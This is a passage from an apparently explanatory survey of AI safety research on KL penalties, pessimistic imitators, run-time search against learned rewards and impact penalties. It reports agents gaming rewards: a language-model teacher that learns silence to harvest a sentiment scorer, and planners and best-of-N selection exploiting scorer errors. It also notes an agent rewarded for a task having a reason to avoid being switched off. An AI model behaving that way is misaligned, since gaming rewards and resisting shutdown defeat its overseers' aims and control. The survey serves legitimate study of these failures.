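A cruder calculation covers the near future. Writing down any number T takes about log₂ T bits, plus a few to mark where it ends. Describing the event "step T has arrived" therefore never takes many more bits than that, and doubling the length of the record adds only about one bit, or 0.7 nats. Designers who want to rule out the switch could raise their KL limit by at most about 0.7 nats each time they doubled their data.

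Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that are missing from even enormous datasets.

### A teacher who learns to say nothing

To test whether any of this happens in a real system, the team trained a language-model agent to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text, served as the baseline and wrote the student's lines. A second model rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

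The experimenters first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but could not find a strength that worked. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty stopped it from learning anything. They instead built the agent so that its divergence from Mixtral could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. Most of the divergence from Mixtral came in the first few turns. After those, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent added little divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher used nearly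 all of its budget on the same strategy but was silent less consistently.

GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the agent that had moved less far from the baseline. The table shows how often it chose the first agent in each pair:

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against baseline | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against baseline | 15.3% | 29.0% |
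| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

These figures come from three agents with a budget of 20 nats and three with 10. The team trained a fourth agent with 10 nats but discarded it because it earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it is reasonable for studying what a well-optimised agent does, but the results therefore overstate how reliably training leads to silence at the smaller budget.

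A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the baseline does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent is further from real teachers than from Mixtral, as the argument implies. They did not measure this, though.

The experiment tests only part of the theory. The teacher could stay silent from the first turn, so it did not wait for a new event. Silence is simple, but not because it earns a high reward, so the experiment does not test the claim that nearly optimal plans are simple. Language models also tend to continue any pattern already in a transcript, which could explain why the penalty for silence became small even if the model did not reason carefully about unfamiliar situations.

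### Total divergence and divergence per token

Developers often report KL divergence per token, which can make a large change look small. A budget of 20 nats is 0.078 nats per token over 256 tokens and 0.039 over 512, but the lower figure does not necessarily mean that the agent behaves more like the baseline. When the team trained the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, the 10-nat teacher gave empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat teacher gave them more often. Switching to empty replies used the KL budget only once, so a longer conversation gave the agent more time to be silent after the switch.

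A limit per token is therefore much weaker for agents that run for a long time. At 0.078 nats per token, an agent that writes a million tokens is allowed to deviate by a total of 78,000 nats, far more than the switch in the theorem requires. A limit on the total prevents this, but the designers then have to decide how long a period it covers, and a useful agent that runs for months will gradually use up a small limit on harmless differences.

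### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the baseline with a more cautious imitator, which was designed to act by itself in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). Like the ideal imitator, it weighs many models of the demonstrator. It ranks them by weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. If these models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

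Suppose two models of the porters remain plausible, with weights of 60% and 40%, and α is 0.1, so both count:

| | Long way | Short way | Knock the vase over | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (60%) | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Model B (40%) | 80% | 15% | 5% | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | 86% | 12% | 2% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 80% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

The ordinary imitator averages the models, so an agent with a budget of ln 50 ≈ 3.9 nats could always knock the vase over. If the pessimistic imitator is the baseline, no finite budget is large enough to allow this.

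The guarantee depends on the true model of the porters being among the top ones. Let w be the weight it had at the start. If α is less than δ · w, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model stays in the top set for ever. The pessimistic imitator then never gives an action more probability than the porters do, so

KL(agent ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(agent ‖ porters)

Cohen and colleagues prove in Theorem 4 that any agent that stays within b nats of the pessimistic imitator also stays within b nats of the porters. They summarise the new rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

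The theorem gives the designers only as much safety as a KL limit to the real porters would. If the porters do something once in a billion trips, an agent with a KL budget of 10 nats can still do it about half the time, because the divergence is then 0.5 × ln(0.5 × 10⁹) + 0.5 × ln 0.5, or about 9.7 nats.

### How often it has to ask

An imitator that always asked for help would be perfectly safe and of no use. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that asking becomes rarer. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, and there are |A| possible actions, then on average

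θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + … ≤ |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

The sum is finite, so the probability of asking must eventually become small, but the total number of requests can still be unlimited. For example, an imitator that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would meet the condition and make about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

The right-hand side can also be enormous. In a toy example, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had an imitator recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, who would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million models, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. If the models started with equal weights, the bound is about 10⁵⁰. In practice, the imitator asked the demonstrator about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The example is encouraging,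 but the demonstrator behaved very simply and was one of the models the imitator considered.

They also prove that an event which is unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely when the imitator takes over, but the bound is very loose. With two actions, α = 0.1, a true model that starts with half the weight, and 1,000 steps, the bound is uninformative unless the demonstrator's probability for the event is below about e^(−4,900).

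Designers do not know w, because they do not know which model is true. If α is too large, the true model may drop out of the top set and the guarantee fails. If α is very small, many far-fetched models stay in the set, and the imitator keeps asking. Starting with a long period of demonstrations usually helps, because it raises the true model's weight and allows a larger α. But if no model exactly matches the demonstrator, which is likely with real people, the proofs do not apply.

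Even slight disagreement between models can add up to a large divergence for an agent that writes long texts. Suppose the pessimistic imitator leaves 1% of its probability unassigned at each token, and that this is its chance of asking for help. It would then write 1,000 tokens without asking in only about one of 23,000 attempts. An agent that never asks would diverge from the imitator by at least 1,000 × −ln 0.99 ≈ 10 nats, whatever words it chose. That would use up the smaller budget in the teacher experiment before the agent had improved on the baseline at all.

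### What carries over to trained networks

Cohen and colleagues could not test their remedy in 2024 because nobody knew how to compute even a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator for a large model. One shortcut is to train several networks and treat them as the top set. The team was reluctant to recommend this where a failure could be catastrophic, unless there was a strong argument that the networks covered every important possibility. Networks trained on similar data may all make the same mistake, in which case taking the lowest of their probabilities would not correct it.

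The warning about ordinary imitators applies to language models more readily than the remedy does. A language model gives every token some probability, so the penalty for unwanted behaviour is always finite. Whether that penalty is especially small for simple behaviours depends on how neural networks generalise. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has argued that they generalise well because they roughly share Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs, and the silent teacher is consistent with that.

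The strategy of waiting for a new event is harder to transfer. An agent that learns by trial and error gets no reward for what it does after an event that never happens in training, so it would have to plan ahead or generalise from other situations to use the strategy. Current agents can plan, but developers usually apply the KL penalty only in training, so an agent in use has no KL budget to save. For such agents, the more immediate lesson is that a small KL divergence from a predictive model is weak evidence that a person would behave the same way.

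Imitation itself may still be safe. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) consider six arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction, and explain why they think each one fails. On their view, the danger comes from adding a planner that exploits the imitator's uncertainty to get high rewards.

### Objections to staying close to people

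On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the paper by Cohen and colleagues objected that people will want an AI to do things they could not do themselves, an objection that quantilizers also face. Another reader argued that rewards extend to new situations better than habits do. A person can recognise a won game of chess or a cure for malaria, even if no person would take some of the steps towards it.

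Cohen and colleagues accept much of this objection. They expect their approach to allow somewhat better than human performance, but they have no plan for reaching the highest levels safely. The objection also assumes that the reward is still right in the new situation, and designers of a proxy reward cannot count on that.

The same discussion compared the silent teacher to the small, carefully chosen changes that make an image classifier fail. One reader suggested applying the KL penalty to summaries of a conversation as well as to its tokens, since a conversation can incur little penalty on each token and still look very odd in summary. A penalty based on the real teachers would already be large for such a conversation, because they would almost never produce it. Penalizing summaries might help when the imitator is imperfect, but the reader had not tested this.

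### Attempts to make caution practical

Later work has used parts of the same idea in settings where they can be computed. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the top set to block dangerous actions. The system estimates an action's probability of causing harm under each model in the set, and rejects the action if the highest estimate is above a threshold. If the true model is in the set, the highest estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

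Bengio and colleagues tested this on a small gambling problem with ten options and at most 1,024 models, few enough to calculate everything exactly. A payout above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With α near 1, the system rarely rejected anything and explosions were common, while with α near 0 it rejected almost everything. At values in between, it performed about as well as averaging the models' estimates of harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse, so the guarantee gave no clear practical advantage in this test. They add that in a large system, approximating the weights alone is an unsolved problem, and approximating the top set is much harder.

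Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid the weights by starting from a fixed list of models, some of which may be malicious. Their method draws an answer from a random model and accepts it with a probability that depends on the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. After R failed attempts, it gives no answer. They prove that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, and nobody has to know which models those are. With s = 1 and R = 1, the method gives each answer the lowest probability that any model assigns to it, which is the pessimistic imitator's rule applied to whole answers.

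In a test with 30 prompts, one of three image sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would produce such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never did, and it declined to answer 37% of the time at R = 1 but never at R = 4. The test was easy because the malicious source gave all its probability to a single picture that the others would almost never produce. Kalai and colleagues warn that for long texts, even harmless language models may overlap so little that the method would nearly always decline. The method is better suited to short answers, such as yes-or-no decisions.

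Agreement between models can also help earlier, during training. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several policies on separate parts of the preference data and combine them with a worst-case rule that favours responses the policies agree on. This is practical because it needs neither a separate reward model nor a posterior over every possible policy. But the method guards against having too little preference data, not against misjudging what people would do in a new situation, which is the pessimistic imitator's purpose.

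Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, study when an agent should ask for help if it cannot undo its mistakes and may meet infinitely many different situations. Their agent asks a mentor when its situation is unlike any it has seen, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. They prove that its average shortfall compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both tend to zero. The proof relies on the assumption that similar situations call for similar actions, instead of on weighing every possible model.

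Under that assumption, the bound tightens slowly when situations differ in many ways. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the shortfall per step after T steps shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), so with n = 10, a million steps reduce it only by about half. The agent also learns only to match its mentor, not to surpass it. An earlier agent, from Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), does pursue a reward, assuming the worst among plausible models of the world. Cohen and Hutter prove that it at least matches its mentor in the long run, but they can argue only informally that it would do much better.

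An agent can also stop instead of acting. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study imitators in environments that work differently from the one where people gave the demonstrations. An ordinary imitator has to choose an action even where the demonstrations provide no information about what to do, but their imitator may stop. Stopping is safe in a conversation but may not be in a moving car, so designers would still need a safe way for the agent to hand over control.

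*Safety cases for Pessimism*, a forum essay, suggests limiting this caution to a few chosen questions, such as whether the agent is telling a lie. The agent would assume the worst about those questions and use ordinary averages for everything else, so it would ask for help far less often. But the designers would have to know in advance which questions matter.

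## Planners that search against a learned reward

A penalty that applies only in training does not limit what an agent does with extra computation once it is in use. Many agents now search at run time. They propose several plans or answers, score each with a learned reward (called a scorer or verifier in this role) and act on the one that scores best. Such an agent can exploit errors in the learned reward even if its training never encouraged this.

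### How a sampling planner chooses

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured how much this kind of search lowers the true reward in simulated robots. Their planner uses Model Predictive Path Integral control (MPPI), a standard form of sampling-based control. The baseline is a cloned policy, a network trained to copy demonstrations of a task. At each step, the planner takes the cloned policy's plan for the next 20 actions and makes 256 noisy variants of it. It simulates each variant, sums the learned reward to get a score, and weights the variant in proportion to exp(score/λ). It then takes the weighted average of the variants, carries out only the first action, and plans again from the robot's new state.

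The number λ is the temperature. These weights have the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with λ in place of β. A plan that scores one point more than another gets about 1.4 times the weight at λ = 3, which Bakshi and Bose call gentle search. At λ = 0.01, which they call hard search, it gets e¹⁰⁰ times the weight, so the planner effectively picks the top plan.

The number of candidate plans and their source also limit how far the search moves from the baseline. Picking the best of N plans resembles quantilizing with q = 1/N, so a smaller N is a tighter limit. The planner can only choose among the plans it is given, so generating them as small variations on a cloned policy keeps it among familiar movements. Designers may raise N because they have spare computing power, without noticing that this loosens a constraint.

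### When a high score guarantees nothing

Let wᵢ be the factor by which the planner raises the weight of plan i, so that wᵢ = 1 for every plan if it does not select at all. The distance it moves from its proposals is

s = √( average of (wᵢ − 1)² )

which is the square root of the χ² divergence. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the proposals. Only the spread of the errors matters, because overrating every plan equally changes no choices. Bakshi and Bose's Lemma 1 is then

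| true gain − scored gain | ≤ σ · s

where a gain is the improvement over the average proposal. This is a tighter version of the χ² bounds used for training.

Suppose the 256 scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the error spread is 0.5. Subtracting σ · s from the scored gain leaves the true gain the planner can count on:

| Planner chooses equally among | Average score above the mean | Distance s | Guaranteed true gain |
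|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 plans | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The best 128 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| The best 64 | 1.27 | 1.7 | 0.40 |
| The best 16 | 1.95 | 3.9 | 0.01 |
| The single best | 2.8 | 16.0 | −5.2 |

Picking only the top-scoring plan moves a distance of √255 ≈ 16, so its score could be off by as much as 8, which is more than the 2.8 by which it exceeds the mean. This worst case requires all the error to fall on the top plan. A scorer could produce it by overrating that plan by 8 points and scoring the other 255 correctly, which gives an error spread of only 0.5.

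Sampling more plans weakens the guarantee. With 10,000 plans, the top score is typically about 3.9 above the mean, but the distance is 100, so the guarantee falls to about −46. The KL divergence grows much less. For best-of-N selection, it is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, a bound analysed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024). This bound is 4.5 nats for 256 plans and 8.2 for 10,000.

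Theorem 1 identifies the best the planner can do if it knows only the size of the error spread. If σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores themselves, no way of choosing guarantees a gain, because error could account for all the differences between plans. If σ is smaller, the best weights are

w = max(0, (score − c)/λ), with λ chosen so that λ · s = σ

where c is a cut-off that makes the weights average 1. Weights now rise in a straight line above the cut-off instead of exponentially. In the example they guarantee a gain of about 0.53. Since a learned score has no natural units, Bakshi and Bose also restate the condition: a gain can be guaranteed exactly when scores and true returns correlate positively across the planner's own proposals.

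### Robots that leave the drawer shut

Bakshi and Bose tested the planner on two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and on a robot arm that opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. They trained the scorers on comparisons between pairs of clips. Crowd workers compared the walkers, and a simulated judge who sometimes erred compared the arm's movements. Bakshi and Bose also compared some of the arm's clips themselves, blind. The planner had an exact simulator of the physics, so a wrong model of the world could not explain a bad result. The table gives the average true return:

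| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Plain average of the noisy plans | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Perfect scorer, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Learned scorer, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
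| Learned scorer, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

With a scorer trained on human labels, hard search cut the return on the drawer task by 76% compared with the cloned policy. It failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs, while the cloned policy opened it in all 10. With a perfect scorer, the same hard search beat the cloned policy on every task except Hopper.

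Some losses had causes other than the scorer. On HalfCheetah, noise in the proposals already lowered the return from 412 to 233, and hard search recovered a little of that. Hopper often fell over under hard search even with a perfect scorer, because a 20-step plan ends too early to include the reward lost after a fall.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual check on a scorer, did not reveal the problem. It ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 and was highest for the human-label scorer that kept the drawer shut. The person who labelled that scorer's 300 pairs had found 55 too close to call. When the experimenters put all 300 in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and the result was the same when they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they kept only the clear pairs, in true order, the drawer never opened. Most of a planner's proposals differ only slightly, so its scorer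 must correctly rank close pairs, which people find hardest to judge.

Performance depended on how well the scorer ranked the planner's own proposals. The drawer scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels was 88% accurate on held-out comparisons, but its scores for the proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. With that scorer, the arm moved to a corner absent from the training data and stayed there while its estimated return rose. With the scorer trained on human labels, the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle, and its estimated return fell. Bakshi and Bose think each plan looked good when the planner chose it but worse when it replanned.

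Search against a learned scorer improved the return on the window task with every number of labels tested. With 2,000 synthetic labels, it also became safe on the drawer task, but hard search still reduced the return on the plate task from 977 to 319.

### Calibrating the search

The rule in Theorem 1 requires the error spread, which designers do not know. Disagreement among several scorers is a common stand-in, but it underestimated the spread by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same labels share mistakes. Bakshi and Bose instead took 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, ranked each pair by true return and counted how often the scorer agreed. If c is the share of agreement, the estimated correlation is

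ρ = sin( π(c − ½) )

and the rule sets σ to √(1 − ρ²) times the spread of the scores. Agreement on 75 of the 100 pairs gives ρ ≈ 0.71 and an error spread 71% as large as the scores' own. Agreement on 50 or fewer means no search at all.

With this rule, the robot completed the drawer and plate tasks in every run and kept 86–94% of the cloned policy's return. With the human-label scorer, it did not search. The rule is much safer than hard search, but on both tasks the robot would have done better by following the cloned policy without a planner. Hopper was the only task in the table where the rule improved on the cloned policy, and on the window task the rule was too cautious to get the full benefit of search.

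Also, only an experimenter can rank pairs by true return. When the labeller whose labels had trained the scorer ranked the 100 pairs, the rule treated the scorer as reliable, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other labeller's rankings, the planner barely searched and opened the drawer every time. The check cannot detect a mistake that the scorer shares with the person checking it, because their rankings agree. Part of the problem here was that the first labeller called most pairs ties, which left only the easy ones. Correcting for ties restored all ten successes, but it would not remove a real shared bias.

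Labeling the planner's own trajectories helped more than any change to the weights. When Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels to compare these trajectories, hard search on the drawer achieved a return of 834 instead of 504. Also subtracting the scorers' disagreement from their average score raised the return to 975, more than the cloned policy's.

### Picking the best of N

Best-of-N selection is the simplest kind of run-time search. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested it on a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. They scored the candidate actions in a simulator with deliberately added errors, such as noise in object positions. Over 60 test cases, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of episodes completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered safety violations from 10.3%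 to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, 75 candidates gave 49.8% safe completions and 4.5% safety violations.

So search helped on average despite the errors, but it did harm in some groups of tasks. In one group involving simulated human hands, violations rose from 10% with 30 candidates to 18% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose such groups because the effect was strong in them. Their separate analysis of saved decisions gave a general reason for concern. They discarded every action that the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe, but this filter could not catch unsafe actions that the simulator predicted to be safe, and the number of these selected rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

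In language models, too, true quality often rises and then falls as N grows. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain this as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score follow normal distributions, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong answers. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the wrong ones catch up at roughly

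N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

When the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, this happens at about 3,000 answers. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, it happens at about 7. Light-tailed errors were harmless in the earlier analysis of KL penalties because they were independent of the true reward. Here the errors depend on the true reward, since wrong answers get noisier scores. Yano and colleagues found this pattern in most of the real reward models they examined.

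Designers can soften the selection with a temperature, as in MPPI. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, with bounded rewards, this approaches the optimum under a KL penalty as the number of candidates, n, grows. But the best temperature depends on how wrong the scorer is. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. That makes a peak easy to find, but the paper's method needs a sample of answers with known true rewards.

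### Pessimism at run time

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) distinguish the amount of computation from the strength of selection. In best-of-N, the number of sampled answers, N, determines both how many good answers the agent finds and how strongly it exploits the scorer's errors. The paper's bound on how far best-of-N falls short of a good policy includes a term that grows as ε√N, where ε is the scorer's typical error on the model's ordinary answers. They also construct cases where the shortfall grows at this rate.

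Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, draws N answers and uses their scores to set a cut-off. It weights each answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cut-off, using the same straight-line weights as in Theorem 1. It then goes through a set of answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. For a fixed penalty strength, performance is guaranteed to stay at or above a set level however many answers the method draws.

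Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N and InferenceTimePessimism on school mathematics with 8,192 answers per problem. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-N made the language model Phi-3-Mini about 5.6% less accurate than it was without selection, while InferenceTimePessimism made it 0.9% more accurate. With the largest reward model, best-of-N improved accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error. They picked the best penalty strength for each task.

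Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that penalising distance from the whole distribution also rules out unusual answers that are better. They instead lower the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and treat a large prediction error as a sign that an answer is unfamiliar. On school mathematics, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%.

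However, selecting the most familiar of 512 answers and ignoring the reward model scored 80.3%. On a set of harder reasoning problems, this method scored 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for combining familiarity with the reward model. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from preferring typical answers, which would help less on a task where the typical answer is wrong.

Pessimism also cannot correct a safety filter's errors. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that discard answers a safety model rejects and return the highest-scoring of the rest. If the filter wrongly admits one answer in a thousand, and those answers outscore all the safe ones, best-of-N with 1,000 samples returns an unsafe answer about 63% of the time. Limiting the χ² divergence from the distribution of filtered answers limits how much selection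 can amplify these errors, but does not remove them.

In Wachi and colleagues' language-model test, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. When they replaced only the reward model, the share fell to 6.8%. The pessimistic method then did worse than best-of-N, at 8.7%, because it gave up some of the benefit of a reward that happened to rank safe answers higher.

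### From robot arms to more general planners

Lemma 1 holds for any choice from a fixed set of proposals, whether they are robot arm movements or business plans. But many agents build a plan in steps and use the score at each step to decide which partial plans to continue. Wachi and colleagues say that their theory does not cover tree search or agentic planning, where earlier scores affect what the agent proposes next. They suspect that the errors would grow faster there but have not shown it.

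Experiments on step-by-step reasoning fit that suspicion only in part. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, had language models keep up to four partial solutions at a time. When the model's own confidence was the score, a wider search gave no benefit and cost one model 5.4 percentage points. With a reward model trained to judge steps, accuracy rose by up to 8.9 points. They estimate that the largest useful number of candidates is

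1 + exp( Δ² / 2σ² )

where Δ is the difference in quality between right and wrong paths and σ is the scorer's noise. If Δ is three times σ, about 91 candidates are useful, and if the two are equal, fewer than 3. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, improved this kind of search by 17–35% on average by keeping a varied set of partial solutions instead of only the top scorers. A single wrong score is then less likely to eliminate every path that could still succeed.

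Bakshi and Bose also tested one planner that uses earlier scores to propose new plans, the cross-entropy method, which samples plans, keeps the best and samples again around those. It was the strongest planner they tested when the scorer was perfect, but with a learned scorer it exploited the scorer's errors the most on the arm task. On the plate task its return was between 68 and 79, compared with 436 for hard MPPI search, and it never succeeded. This is one method on a few simulated tasks, but the result supports the concern that a better optimiser does more damage with the same flawed reward.

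The robots' failures were clumsy but not dangerous. The scorer was outside the simulated world, so no plan could tamper with it or deceive the people who had trained it, and the experiments provide no evidence about how readily a more capable planner would find such plans. The robots also had a fallback that general planners often lack. When the calibrated rule prevented a search, the arm still opened the drawer by copying demonstrations. If nobody has demonstrated a task, not searching may mean not doing it, and there may be no one who can rank 100 pairs of proposals correctly.

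## Penalising an agent's effect on the world

Under an impact penalty, an agent may act however it likes, but it loses reward for changing the world. Unlike keeping the agent close to a baseline policy, this doesn't require examples of somebody doing the task. Krakovna and colleagues divide the design of such a penalty, whose general form appeared earlier, into choosing a baseline state s′ and choosing a measure d of how far the current state s deviates from it. A poor baseline can give the agent a reason to obstruct other people or undo its own good work. A poor deviation measure can make the penalty no larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

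### Three baseline states

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started work, but it gives the agent a reason to resist changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference and illustrate it with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state. If the agent loses 5 points when this happens, and can reach its goal just as quickly by a route that takes the dish off the belt, it scores higher by depriving the customer of the meal.

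The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never done anything. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. But this baseline can lead to offsetting, where the agent undoes the benefit of its own task. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt and break, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so a whole vase counts as a deviation. If the penalty is 1 point per step and 15 steps remain, the agent loses 15 points by leaving the vase safely on a table. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks three steps later, it loses only 3, so it earns its 50 points and then lets the vase break.

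Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. The agent incurs a penalty once, when it lifts the vase off the belt. From then on, doing nothing leaves the vase on the table, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. Doing nothing never incurs a penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), a paper on agents that imagine the consequences of their actions, adopts this baseline for the same reasons.

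However, comparing single steps misses delayed damage. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing. Designers therefore add inaction rollouts, which simulate what happens if the agent does nothing further. In one simulation the agent drops the vase and then stays idle, and in the other it is idle throughout. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalised for dropping it. Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later steps, giving the kth a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ, so that damage after a fixed cut-off still counts.

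### When an agent should undo its actions

Rollouts do not capture every delayed effect. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Suppose a broken vase costs 4 points in all, and closing the door takes an extra step that costs 1:

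| Baseline | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | −4 | −5 |
| Inaction from the start | −4 | −1 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives the 4-point penalty for the vase when it opens the door, because the rollout assumes that it will do nothing afterwards. Closing the door does not cancel this penalty, so the agent leaves the door open. If the deviation measure also counts improvements, closing the door adds a further penalty, because it saves a vase that would break if the agent did nothing. With the inaction baseline, closing the door brings the world back towards the baseline, so the agent closes it.

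Offsetting is therefore harmful when it undoes the purpose of the task, as with the rescued vase, but useful when it undoes something the agent did only as a means of completing the task. The 2020 paper recommends the inaction baseline, with a task reward that prevents harmful offsetting. For example, the agent could earn points for every time step that the vase is off the belt, instead of once for removing it.

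Lindner and colleagues have three objections to this. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore the side effects of the finished state. Many tasks, such as running a factory, have no finished state. An agent rewarded for as long as its task stays done has a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggest using a causal diagram to find the effects of reaching the goal, and allowing the agent to undo everything else. This would protect the vase and let the agent close the door, but they have no general method for tasks without a clear goal.

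A simpler compromise restarts the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. The rescued vase then becomes part of the baseline, but the open door does not until the agent reaches the shop. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real progress. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this field, considers limiting offsetting to a short period. Undoing a change from a minute ago is usually safe, but undoing one from years ago could hurt people who have come to rely on it.

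Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is a sensible comparison. In a car on a winding road, doing nothing soon leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a driving agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Rollouts have a similar problem with any action that needs a follow-up. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent considering a jump has to assume it will do nothing to prepare for its landing.

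Lindner and colleagues conclude that the baseline should be a safe policy. The 2020 paper argues instead that it should represent what happens by default, good or bad, so that the agent isn't held responsible for things it did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise notes that researchers in this field use the baseline to measure impact, not to judge performance. Doing nothing is a reasonable default for a robot standing in a restaurant. It makes less sense for an agent that is already driving, because the agent would be responsible for a crash that it caused by letting go of the wheel. "Keep following the road" would be a better default there, but designers would have to know about the task to write it.

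### Measuring the deviation

The most direct deviation measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the largest achievable average of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. If it can never get there, R is 0. The unreachability penalty is then

d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

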